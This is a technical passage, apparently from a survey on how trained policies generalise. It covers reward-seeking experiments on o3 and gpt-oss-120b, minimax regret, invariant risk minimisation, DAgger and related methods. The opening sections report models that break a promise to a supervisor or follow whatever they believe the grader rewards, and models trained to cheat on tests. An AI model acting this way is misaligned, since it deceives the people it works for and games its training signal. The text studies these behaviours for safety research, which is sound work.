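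Naming two opposed authorities solves a problem that spoiled the early experiments. When the documents mentioned only one authority, the models tended to assume that the others agreed. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a particular code style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. If the documents say that the grader and the leadership disagree, the model has to choose between them.

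Let $p$ be how often the model shows some feature when it believes that the grader wants it and the other authority doesn't, and let $q$ be how often it shows the feature when the two preferences are swapped. The measure is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Each term is the logit of a rate. A positive value means the model agrees with the grader. Logits keep the measure from being compressed when a feature is already very common or very rare.

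To check the method, they trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the company's leadership. On short Python tasks, where the feature was a way of constructing lists, each copy sided with the authority it was trained to please.

### A broken promise

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to versions of o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model can complete the work only by breaking a promise it made to its supervisor. In one set of documents, the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other set these preferences are swapped.

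| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Each percentage comes from about 300 attempts. The late version did what it believed the grader wanted in both cases. When it believed the grader wanted honesty, it kept its promise 91% of the time, even though the documents in that case said its own developers wanted the task done. It often stated this choice explicitly in its written reasoning.

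The early version broke its promise much less often after fine-tuning on either set of documents than before, probably because both sets discuss honesty at length and so bring it to mind. The late version's 87% was close to its original rate, so the belief that the grader rewards completion hardly changed its behaviour, whereas the opposite belief changed it greatly. This is consistent with the model having already expected its grader to reward completion.

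The late version might simply be better at acting on anything it has read. Højmark and colleagues have some evidence against this from three harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, rose during the run. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as the users and European law, the tendency to favour one of them stayed flat or changed comparatively little. The trend for the grader varied between sets of tasks, and on some the evidence is weak.

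They also tested versions of gpt-oss-120b that someone else had trained to cheat on tests. These models' behaviour changed by 86 percentage points on average when they believed the grader wanted something, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. Training a model to exploit one kind of flaw in its rewards seems to have made it more responsive to graders in general.

The method can distinguish a patchwork of good coding habits from the other two kinds of motive, because what a model has read about graders shouldn't change its behaviour if it has only those habits. The method can't distinguish a model that seeks reward for its own sake from a schemer that seeks reward to survive training, because both act on what they believe the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues include both in their definition of a reward-seeker. They add that a reward-seeker with accurate beliefs may score as well as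 an intent-following model on any training task, so adding more tasks may not remove it.

### The failed replication on Olmo 3

The o3 versions are not public, so others can't repeat the experiment on them. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after RLVR. The effect did not appear. The work was a course project, and its code, documents and all evaluation outputs are public.

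The two results are compatible because they concern different models with different training. Olmo's reinforcement learning was probably far shorter than o3's and may have covered fewer kinds of task. According to the toy model, narrow tricks should win under those conditions. The o3 versions also came from a run without safety training, whereas Olmo went through other stages of training on what a good answer looks like before its RLVR. If those stages made helpfulness common and reward-seeking rare, a short RLVR run might leave helpfulness more common than reward-seeking.

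Another possibility is that the documents had less effect on Olmo's beliefs. The method works only if the model has a concept of its grader that the documents can modify, and Højmark and colleagues expect this concept to be sharper in more capable models. Even their own models often failed to recall the implanted facts on some tasks, and a model that never recalls what the grader rewards will look indifferent to it.

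The effect is unlikely to be peculiar to o3, since the ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b already moved by 33 points. But the experiment compared that version only with versions that had been trained further, so it doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effects of size and pretraining. The main evidence that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking as it goes on is still the single o3 run.

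Olmo's short training seems the most likely explanation for the difference. But the toy model predicts a positive result only when there is enough variety, so it can fit either result unless someone measures the variety and the starting shares beforehand. A more direct check would be to train a copy of Olmo to please its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did with gpt-oss-120b, and then give it the same documents. If that copy followed the grader's supposed preferences, the null result for ordinary Olmo would be good evidence that its RLVR had not made it a reward-seeker. If the copy ignored them too, the documents would be the more likely explanation for the null result.

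## Choosing a criterion for behaviour on unseen inputs

A developer who can predict which policy training will produce may still want a different one. To get it, the developer can change the training objective, or train several policies and keep one. Both approaches require a selection criterion, a rule for ranking policies that fit the training history equally well. One example is to prefer policies with shorter descriptions, but this doesn't distinguish the coin follower from the exit follower when both rules are equally short.

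### Average reward in training

Standard reinforcement learning ranks policies by their average reward on the training levels, so all four fitting policies in the corridor tie. If 1% of the training levels are distinguishing, the coin follower ranks first, but only by 0.01. Training that stops slightly short of the best average may therefore still produce the exit follower, which earns nothing in the distinguishing levels.

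Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels that are distinguishing, scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, and suppose training finds a policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, that policy may maximise the proxy in every level. If a share $\beta$ of the levels in deployment are distinguishing, and maximising the proxy can reduce the return by more than $C$ in each of them, the policy's average loss in deployment can exceed $\beta C$.

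The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible, since it does not account for the network's inductive bias. Longer training should reduce $\varepsilon$, but in one of the games tested it made agents only slightly more likely to learn the intended goal.

### Uncertainty about the environment

Average training reward can also mislead when the new levels come from the same distribution as the old ones. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) gives the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a map. It can learn to read the maps of the training zoos perfectly, so relying on the map is the better policy in every one of them. In new zoos it will misread some maps. If that happens more than 5% of the time, the robot would do better to look through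 the windows.

A small change to the corridor shows the same thing. Suppose a wrong choice no longer ends the episode, and the agent can then go to the other side for a penalty of 0.2. In training, the coin and the exit are together, so an agent that has learned the task is always right the first time. A policy that would try again after a failure therefore gets the same reward as one that wouldn't, so the agent has no incentive to learn to try again.

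Now put the coin and the exit on different sides, and suppose the history leaves a 0.6 chance that the reward is at the coin and a 0.4 chance that it is at the exit. Committing to the coin earns 0.6 on average. Going to the coin and then, if there is no reward, to the exit earns

$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times (1 - 0.2) = 0.92$$

Ghosh and colleagues formalise this as an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is one in which the agent can't see the whole state, and "epistemic" means that what is hidden here is something the agent has not learned. Let $P(M \mid D)$ be the probability of each possible environment $M$ given the training history $D$. Each episode draws one environment from this distribution without revealing which. A policy's value is

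$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\left[J_M(\pi)\right]$$

where $J_M(\pi)$ is its return in environment $M$. If the probabilities are right, this equals the policy's expected return in the test. The agent may see the state perfectly and still face a partly hidden problem, because it doesn't know what the state implies.

In one experiment, an agent had to identify garments in FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. It lost a point for each wrong guess and continued until it was right or had made 20 guesses. The agent was trained on 10,000 pictures with DQN, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action. When it guessed wrong on a new picture, it repeated the same guess until it had used all 20, because its action depended only on the picture, which hadn't changed. Two other policies performed equally well in training and better on new pictures. One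 guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other tried the labels from most to least likely.

A policy without memory can't rule out labels it has already tried, so its best option is to guess at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of the labels' probabilities. With two labels at 0.6 and 0.4, it should choose the likelier one 55% of the time. It then makes about 0.98 wrong guesses on average, compared with 0.4 for a policy that remembers its mistakes and 8 for one that repeats its first guess up to the limit.

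This criterion can favour surprising policies. Suppose an action earns 1 per step in 99% of the possible environments and loses 200 per step in the rest. Always taking it is the best policy in 99% of environments, but it loses about 1 per step on average, twice as much as choosing at random between that action and doing nothing. The policy with the best average may even take an action that is best in no environment. Suppose there are two equally likely environments and two risky actions, each of which earns 1 in a different environment and loses 2 in the other. Both actions lose 0.5 on average, so doing nothing, which earns 0, is better.

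Ghosh and colleagues' practical method, LEEP, trains four policies, each on its own random resample of the training levels. For each action, the combined policy takes the highest probability that any of the four assigns, then rescales these probabilities to sum to 1. During training, a penalty keeps each policy close to the combined one. If all four choose left 90% of the time, so does the combined policy. If two choose left 90% of the time and the other two choose right 90% of the time, it chooses each half the time. The combined policy therefore acts more randomly where the four disagree. The usual method of encouraging random actions does so regardless of how uncertain the agent is.

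With 200 training levels, LEEP got a higher return than PPO on new levels of the Procgen games Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same return in BigFish. With only 50 Maze levels, PPO's test return fell during training to below that of the random policy it started from, while LEEP's did not. Training four policies without LEEP's penalty helped less.

LEEP would be less useful in the corridor. If the coin and the exit are always together in the history, they are also together in every resample of it, so all four policies might learn to follow the exit. Trying the other side also requires that the agent can tell it has failed and that the failure is not too harmful. If the penalty for the second attempt were 1 or more, the agent would gain nothing by making it.

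### Minimax regret

The figure of 0.6 is hard to justify, because a history that fits both rules equally well gives no reason for it. Minimax regret does without probabilities. It picks the policy whose largest regret, or shortfall from the best achievable return, is smallest. In the corridor with a second attempt, the two criteria give these results:

| Policy when the coin and exit are apart | Reward if it is at the coin | Reward if it is at the exit | Average at 0.6 and 0.4 | Largest regret |
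|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin only | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Exit only | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| One side at random, no second attempt | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coin, then exit | 1 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.2 |
| Both, in random order | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues apply minimax regret to a different kind of uncertainty. They assume that the reward is correct in every level, including the distinguishing ones, and that the developer doesn't know how often the policy will meet each level in use. Write $G(\pi; \theta)$ for the regret of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$. Their theorem covers every policy whose largest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible:

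$$\max_\theta G(\pi; \theta) \le \min_{\pi'} \max_\theta G(\pi'; \theta) + \varepsilon$$

Any such policy earns within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average return on any mixture of levels. Because the policy can observe the level, a single policy can be optimal in all of them, so the minimum on the right is zero. The policy's regret is then at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, and so is its average regret over any mixture. In the corridor, setting $\varepsilon = 0.01$ rules out the exit follower, however rare the distinguishing levels are, because its regret in those levels is 1.

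If the policy can't observe the whole level, some regret may be unavoidable, and the guarantee weakens by that amount. Minimising the maximum regret can also lower the average reward in this case. Suppose the agent can't see the coin, which is on the left in 99% of levels, and gets only one attempt. Always going left earns 0.99 on average but has a regret of 1 when the coin is on the right. The minimax regret policy goes each way half the time, which earns 0.5 on average.

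If the agent can't reach the coin in some level, every policy gets a reward of 0 there, so all policies tie when the criterion is to maximise the lowest reward in any level. Every policy's regret in that level is also 0, so the level doesn't affect which policy minimax regret selects.

Researchers approximate the criterion by training the agent alongside an adversary, a procedure that searches for levels where the agent's regret is high and uses them for training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared this with plain training on random levels in three maze games. In the first game, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, and in the second, it is usually on a dish. In the third, a mouse collects keys to open chests. Levels in this game usually have 3 keys and 10 chests, but the distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in the underlying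 training distribution from 0.001% to 10% and tested the agents only on distinguishing levels.

Plain training produced the intended behaviour only when distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the levels in the corner and keys games, and about 1% in the dish game. In the corner game, every regret-based method succeeded with 1%, and some succeeded with less. The adversaries usually raised the proportion of distinguishing levels well above their share in the underlying distribution, as the theory predicts for an agent that pursues the proxy.

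The theorem assumes an adversary that finds the worst level in the whole family. The simpler adversary, prioritised level replay, can only store and reuse levels it happens to sample. The other, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of stored levels. To calculate regret, both need the best achievable return in a level. This normally has to be estimated, usually as the best return the agent has achieved there. If a level allows a return of 3, and the agent's best so far is 1 and its average 0.9, the true regret is 2.1 but the estimate is 0.1, so the adversary may discard the level that the agent most needs to train on.

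This seems to have happened in the keys game, where agents rarely achieve a high return in a distinguishing level by chance. ACCEL with estimated regret did worse there than plain training. When the experimenters instead computed the best return exactly, ACCEL was robust in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tested, down to one in 100,000. With no distinguishing levels, it could succeed only if its alterations could create some.

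Regret can rarely be computed exactly outside such games. The assumption that the reward is correct may be even harder to meet, since a reward function is most likely to be wrong in unusual levels that its designer didn't consider. An adversary would find those levels and train the agent more thoroughly on the mistake.

### Relations that hold across environments

Minimax regret needs levels in which the proxy earns less. Another approach looks for differences between parts of the training history, and can use them even if the proxy works well in every part. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cows from camels by their backgrounds. If 80% of cows stand on grass in photographs from one country and 90% in another, the link between cows and grass varies, but the link between cows and their shape should not.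 A classifier that uses only stable links has a better chance of working in a third country. Ordinary training shuffles the photographs together, which discards the information about how the links differ between countries.

The method matters most when the proxy is the better predictor in training. In Colored MNIST, a test by Arjovsky and colleagues, images of digits have labels that match the digit's group (low or high) 75% of the time. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% at test time. Plain training on the mixture favours colour, which is right 85% of the time on average if the two training environments are the same size. A classifier that uses only the digit would be right 75% of the time in all three environments.

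Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), looks for an internal representation on which the same final classifier is optimal in every environment. The practical version adds a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \left( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2 \right)$$

Here $R^e$ is the loss in environment $e$, $\Phi$ is the predictor, and $w$ is a number that multiplies its output. The penalty is large if scaling the outputs up or down would lower the loss in some environment, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. A predictor that uses colour with 85% confidence is overconfident in the first training environment and underconfident in the second, so no single scale suits both. A predictor that uses the digit with 75% confidence has the right confidence in both environments.

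A regression shows how the coefficients reveal an unstable link. Suppose $X_1$ causes $Y$ with noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$ with noise of variance 1. The best prediction of $Y$ from both variables is

$$\hat{Y} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2 + 1} X_1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + 1} X_2$$

If $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in another, the coefficient on $X_1$ when predicting from both variables falls from 0.091 to 0.048. When predicting from $X_1$ alone, it is 1 in both environments. The prediction from both variables is more accurate in training, but it becomes useless if someone sets $X_2$ to a million, while the prediction from $X_1$, the cause, still works.

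Arjovsky and colleagues prove, for linear models only, that invariance across the training environments extends to all valid changes of this sort if there are enough environments and they differ sufficiently. With 10 input variables and a representation of rank 5, the theorem requires more than seven environments, though they found that two were often enough in practice. Adding environments does not help if the proxy is equally reliable in all of them. For example, if the coin and the exit are together in every batch of corridor levels, both cues are invariant.

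Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, found that no method they tested did much better than plain training on more realistic data. They trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods on seven image datasets, holding out one environment at a time. When they chose settings using data from the training environments, plain training averaged 67.0% accuracy, IRM 66.0% and the best method 67.2%. They attribute the strength of plain training to a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation, which means training on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of each image.

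Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's results on Colored MNIST suggest one reason why IRM gained so little. When they chose settings on data from the training environments, plain training scored 52.0% and IRM 51.8%, averaged over the held-out environments. When they chose settings on the test environment, plain training scored 58.5% and IRM 70.2%. IRM can find the better rule, but only with suitable settings, such as the value of $\lambda$, and settings that lead the model to rely on colour score better on validation data where colour predicts the label well. They conclude that every such method depends on an assumption about what stays the same, which one can't test in advance.

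Researchers are still developing variants of the idea, such as the one for unlabelled data in *Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025). The 2020 comparison covers image classifiers that are small by current standards, so it doesn't show how these methods would affect a large language model. It does show that a developer should compare any such method with well-tuned plain training, using settings chosen without data from the test environment.

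### What an agent that generalises must have learned

Stable links are often causal, so one might prefer policies that contain an accurate model of causes and effects. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that sufficiently robust agents must contain such a model. If an agent has low regret after a wide range of changes to its environment, such as fixing a variable at some value or shifting it by a constant, one can use its policies to reconstruct a causal model of everything that affects its reward. The model is exact if the agent is optimal, and its error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small.

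The proof uses the point where the agent changes its decision. Suppose the coin is hidden and lies on the right with probability $p$. Experimenters tell the agent that they have moved the coin to the left in a share $q$ of levels, and increase $q$ until the agent switches from right to left. An optimal agent switches when $(1-q)p = 1/2$. If it switches at $q = 0.375$, then $p = 0.8$. Applying mixtures of changes to every variable in the same way shows which variables affect which others, and by how much.

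The result limits what any training method can achieve. Records of a disease and a symptom may be equally consistent with either one causing the other, but the direction matters on a ward where every patient has had a treatment that suppresses the symptom. A system trained only on the records isn't guaranteed to adapt correctly to that ward, however good its learning algorithm. It needs further assumptions or some data from after such a change.

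The theorem applies only to an agent that copes with all mixtures of these changes on all the relevant variables, though the agent is allowed to know which change has occurred. An agent that copes with fewer changes may need only part of the causal model. The proof also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment before the reward arrives, which excludes most tasks with several steps. Richens and Everitt expect they could remove this restriction.

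Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, cover many goals in one environment instead of many environments. Their agent receives a goal made up of as many as $n$ sub-goals and succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. From its choices, one can estimate the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

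$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The estimate comes from giving the agent a choice between two goals. For example, it can aim either for a door to open at most 30 times in 100 tries or for it to open more often than that. Its choice shows which outcome is more likely, and repeating this with numbers other than 30 narrows down the probability. With $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error bound is 0.25 for goals of up to 10 sub-goals and 0.075 for up to 100. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the bound at 100 sub-goals is about 0.005, five times the probability itself. An agent can therefore meet the requirement while knowing very little about rare events.

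The theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent observes completely, with fixed transition probabilities and a way to get from any state to any other. It also requires goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for immediate outcomes without its policy revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

Real agents are very good at some goals and hopeless at others, which breaks the assumption that the failure rate applies to every goal. In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues' agents failed completely at some goals, but the recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error shrank with $n$ at about the rate the theorem gives. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) accounts for this unevenness by certifying individual transitions instead of the whole model.

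*Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (Nayebi, 2026) describes an extension to agents that see only part of their environment and do well only on average. Suppose two situations look the same now but call for opposite bets about what will happen next, because of something that happened earlier. An agent that has forgotten the difference must lose one of the bets, so it can have low average regret across many such bets only if it remembers. The extension covers only what the agent needs to predict about observable outcomes, because different hidden processes can produce the same observations.

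None of these theorems helps to choose between the coin and the exit. Each assumes an agent that does well by a given reward or on given goals, and shows what that agent must know. An exit follower could contain a perfect model of the corridor and use it to reach the exit faster. Failure to recover an accurate model from an agent is evidence that the agent won't cope with many shifts or goals, but recovering one doesn't show what the agent will use it for.

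### Keeping several policies and asking

A developer can also postpone the choice. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) train one network with several output layers, called heads, each trained to fit the labelled data. They also train the heads to give statistically independent answers on unlabelled examples of the new kind of input. Finally, they ask for labels on the examples where the heads disagree most, and keep the head that gets the most of them right.

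They use independence because disagreement alone can be uninformative. A head that gives the opposite of another head's answers always disagrees with it, yet uses the same features. In the corridor, one can measure dependence by mutual information, the number of bits that one policy's answer gives about another's. When all four levels are equally common, the coin follower and the exit follower have a mutual information of 0. The two odd policies also disagree on both unseen levels, but their mutual information is 0.12 bits, and that of any other pair is 0.31 bits. The most independent pair is therefore the two policies that each use a single cue, and one label is then enough to choose between them.

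Lee and colleagues tested this on photographs in which every waterbird had water behind it and every landbird had land. They measured accuracy on the worst-scoring combination of bird and background.

| Method, with two heads or models | Accuracy on the worst combination |
|---|---|
| Two networks trained separately | 34.8% |
| Two networks trained separately, then labels to choose between them | 36.0% |
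| Heads trained to be independent, then labels to choose between them | 82.4% |

Labels made little difference for the separate networks, probably because both relied on the background, so neither was a good choice. This is another reason not to trust agreement between copies that differ only in their seed. On images that joined a digit to a vehicle, ordinary networks use only the digit, but a single label was enough to identify the head that used the vehicle.

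The method needs unlabelled examples in which the features predict different labels, so the developer must already have some idea of what the new inputs look like. It can also do worse than other methods when the training data already contains some of these examples. On the standard version of CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities, its accuracy on the worst group was 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for another method, when both used group labels to choose their settings.

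Instead of choosing one head before use, the developer can keep them all and have the system ask a person, or do nothing, when the heads disagree. In the original corridor, where the agent has one attempt, committing to the coin has an expected reward of 0.6 if the chance that the reward is there is 0.6. If asking reduces the reward by $c$ and always gets the right answer, it yields $1 - c$, which is better when $c$ is below 0.4. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a similar approach for cases where no distinguishing level is available before use, in which the agent gives up some reward to consult an expert.

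Abstaining works only if doing nothing is safe, which is true of a program that sorts photographs but not of a car on a motorway. In long tasks, even rare disagreements can make an interruption likely. If the policies disagree at 1% of steps, independently of one another, a 100-step task has a 63% chance of at least one interruption. A developer who responds by ignoring small disagreements may miss an important one. If every policy the developer kept follows the exit, the system will go there without asking.

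### What each criterion needs

The criteria require different information, so the choice between them depends partly on what the developer can find out before deploying the policy.

| Criterion | What the developer needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Average training reward | Training levels in roughly the proportions expected in use | A proxy that fails only in rare levels costs too little for training to remove it |
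| Expected reward under uncertainty | Probabilities for the environments that fit the history | The probabilities are wrong, or the agent can't notice or afford a first mistake |
| Minimax regret | A correct reward in every level, and the best achievable return there | The adversary misses rare levels or misjudges regret, or unlikely levels dominate the choice |
| Invariance | Environments in which the proxy's link to the target differs | The proxy is equally reliable in all of them, or tuning favours it again |
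| An accurate causal or world model | Tests on many shifts or goals | The model is accurate but the agent pursues the wrong goal |
| Several policies, with questions or abstention | Unlabelled inputs of the new kind, and a person to ask or a safe default | All the policies make the same mistake |

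## Changing the training history so that fewer unwanted policies fit

A developer can add to the training history so that some policies no longer fit it, instead of using a selection criterion to rank those that do. In the corridor, adding one level with the coin and the exit on different sides removes two of the four candidates. In larger problems, it is harder to know which inputs to add. The easiest to find are those the policy reaches through its own mistakes.

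### Corrections on the learner's own states

An imitator trains on states that the expert visited and then has to act in states that it brings about itself. To see why its extra cost can grow as $T^2\epsilon$, let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that it disagrees with the expert at step $t$ on the expert's own path, so that the average over all $T$ steps is $\epsilon$. A first mistake at step $t$ can spoil that step and every later one, at a cost of at most 1 each. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

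$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t \;=\; T^2\epsilon$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the bound is 10. An imitator reaches it if all its errors fall on the first step and it never recovers. It then makes a wrong first move in 10% of episodes and loses all 100 steps in each. If the errors are spread evenly over the steps and it still never recovers, the expected loss is about 5 steps per episode.

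Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It first trains a policy to imitate an expert's demonstrations. The policy then acts, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. DAgger adds these labelled states to the earlier data, retrains the policy and repeats. It returns the policy that did best on validation data.

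The proof that this helps replaces the expert with the learner one step at a time. Suppose the learner acts for the first $t$ steps and the expert finishes the episode. Compare this with handing over to the expert one step earlier. The two arrangements differ only in who acts at step $t$, which matters only if the learner and the expert disagree there. If one wrong action costs at most $u$ more than the right one when the expert takes over afterwards, the expected difference is at most $u$ times the probability of disagreement. Adding up the $T$ differences gives

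$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

where $J$ is the total cost of an episode and $\epsilon$ is now the error rate on the learner's own states. With $u = 1$ and the same numbers as before, the extra cost is at most 0.1.

The value of $u$ depends on whether the expert could recover. A driver can steer a car back from the edge of the road in a few steps, so $u$ is small. If the car goes over a cliff, one mistake can ruin all the remaining steps, so $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is 10 again.

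The two error rates may also differ, because the learner's own states are more varied than the expert's and may be harder. If the learner errs on 1% of them instead of 0.1%, the bound rises from 0.1 to 1. The guarantee requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, though fewer may be enough in practice. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, extra laps of ordinary demonstrations did not improve the imitator, because the laps were similar and rarely showed how to recover from mistakes. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off the track.

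The method needs an expert who can label states that someone else reached. People find it hard to give the right steering angle for a car they are not driving. Reinforcement learning avoids this difficulty because the agent's own actions produce its training states and the reward replaces the expert's labels.

### Extra information that makes an imitator worse

Letting an imitator observe more cues allows more policies to fit the training history. Suppose the corridor has a third two-valued cue that always coincides with the coin and the exit in training. There are then eight possible inputs, but the history still contains only two of them, so $2^6 = 64$ policies fit instead of four.

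In 2019 Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine described a damaging case that they called causal confusion. A car's dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. An imitator that can see the light may learn to brake when it is on, although it is braking that turns the light on.

Suppose that in 1,000 frames of driving the expert brakes twice, for 50 frames each, and the brake light shows whether the brake was on in the previous frame. A policy that copies the light is wrong only when braking starts or stops, which is four frames in 1,000. A policy that brakes when it detects pedestrians and is wrong on 2% of frames makes five times as many errors on held-out demonstrations. But when the policy that copies the light drives, the light is off at the start, so the policy never brakes and the light never comes on.

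De Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem in simple control tasks and Atari games, where imitators did worse when they were also given the previous action as an input. To fix this, they trained a network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then used a few expert answers or a few scored episodes to find the right subset. DAgger should help too, because a policy that brakes only when the dashboard brake light is on will soon drive towards a pedestrian with the light off, and the expert will label that frame "brake".

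### More levels and more kinds of level

When a program generates the levels, adding more takes little effort. Whether this removes an unwanted policy depends on how often the generator produces a level where that policy fails. If each level has probability $p$ of making the policy fail, the probability that none of $N$ levels does is $(1-p)^N$. For $p = 1\%$, this is 13% with 200 levels and 0.7% with 500. If $p = 0$, the generator never produces such a level, so adding more levels does not remove the policy.

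Karl Cobbe and colleagues measured how many training levels agents need to generalise to new ones. In their 2018 CoinRun study, agents still did better on their training levels than on new ones after training on 16,000 levels. In their 2019 Procgen study, agents in some games needed as many as 10,000 levels to close most of the gap. These figures apply only to new levels from the same generator. Langosco and colleagues' agent trained on 100,000 levels and still ran past the coin when it was moved, because the coin had been in the same place in every training level.

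Domain randomisation varies features that the designer considers irrelevant or can't measure. In 2017 Josh Tobin and colleagues trained a network to locate objects using only simulated images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. It located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. No texture was a reliable cue in training, and designers hope the network will treat real images as one more random variation. The designer still has to identify which features to vary. If a feature affects the right action, as friction does for a robot's grip, the policy also needs some way to sense it or infer it during the episode. Otherwise the policy has to compromise between the possible values.

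Similar evidence has come from robots trained on human demonstrations. In work presented in 2025, Fanqi Lin and colleagues had robots pour water and tidy a computer mouse in rooms absent from the training data. Success depended mainly on how many different rooms and objects the demonstrations covered. After a certain point, more demonstrations in the same room made little difference. The same year, the company Physical Intelligence tested its household policy π0.5 in unseen homes. When trained on data from about 100 homes, the policy did nearly as well as a version trained on data from the test homes.

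Adding tasks can also make learning harder. *Decoupled Behavioral Cloning for Scalable Inductive Generalization in RL from Specifications* (Subramanian, Roy and Bansal, 2026) studies families of related tasks, such as moving successive blocks from one tower to another. An earlier method used the rewards from all the training tasks at once to learn one rule for turning each task's policy into the policy for the next. As the number of tasks grew, those rewards became noisy and conflicting, and training became unstable.

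Subramanian and colleagues instead trained a separate teacher for each task and then fitted the shared rule to the teachers' actions. On simulated cars, drones and a robot arm, this generalised 6.19 times as well to unseen tasks as the earlier method. The teachers' successful runs covered too few states, so the researchers added states from early exploration and random starts. A teacher's own action could be wrong in these added states, so they also trained a filter to discard states where the action was probably unreliable. DAgger's expert can be wrong in the same way whenever it is a trained network.

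### Varied solutions before reinforcement learning

A language model's training history can vary in its solutions as well as its problems. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) compared two equal-sized sets of correct solutions from the same pool, one with varied sequences of reasoning steps and the other with similar sequences. They fine-tuned a copy of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on each set, then gave both copies the same reinforcement learning on 384 kinds of generated puzzle.

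The measure was the share of problems that a model solved at least once in eight attempts. On 321 kinds of puzzle absent from the fine-tuning data, the copy trained on varied solutions scored 16.9 percentage points higher. Across all the test puzzles, it solved 1,133 that the other copy missed and missed 53 that the other copy solved. Both copies had since trained on every kind of puzzle during reinforcement learning, so the 321 kinds were missing only from the fine-tuning stage. But the copy trained on varied solutions also did better on puzzles harder than any in either stage.

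One possible reason lies in how this type of reinforcement learning works. The model makes $G$ attempts at each problem, and the algorithm strengthens those that score above the group's average. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, there is nothing to strengthen. When each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of a mixed result is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

A model that solves every problem half the time gets a signal from 99% of problems when $G = 8$, while a model with the same 50% accuracy that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest gets no signal. Zhang and colleagues tested another pair of copies of the Olmo model, one fine-tuned on varied solutions and the other on similar solutions, both from a different collection. Before any reinforcement learning, the copy trained on varied solutions produced mixed results on 54.7% of 64 mathematics problems, compared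 with 46.9% for the other copy. This difference is only five problems, so it is weak support for the explanation. The puzzle comparison also rests on single runs.

Varied solutions sometimes helped more than varied puzzles. Fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on solutions from twelve other models instead of one raised its score on a separate set of puzzles by about 18 points, counting a puzzle as solved if any of 64 attempts succeeded. Increasing the kinds of puzzle in the fine-tuning data from 16 to 399 added at most 6.4 points, and less than half a point when the solutions already came from twelve models. These tests all measured ability, and every solution was correct, so the results give no reason to expect that this kind of variety would improve the choice between two goals that lead to the same correct answers.

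### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

The effect of a training example on a language model depends on what the example suggests about its author, so a developer can change that effect without changing the answer in the example. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on prompts that included an instruction to show the unwanted trait, then tested it without that instruction.

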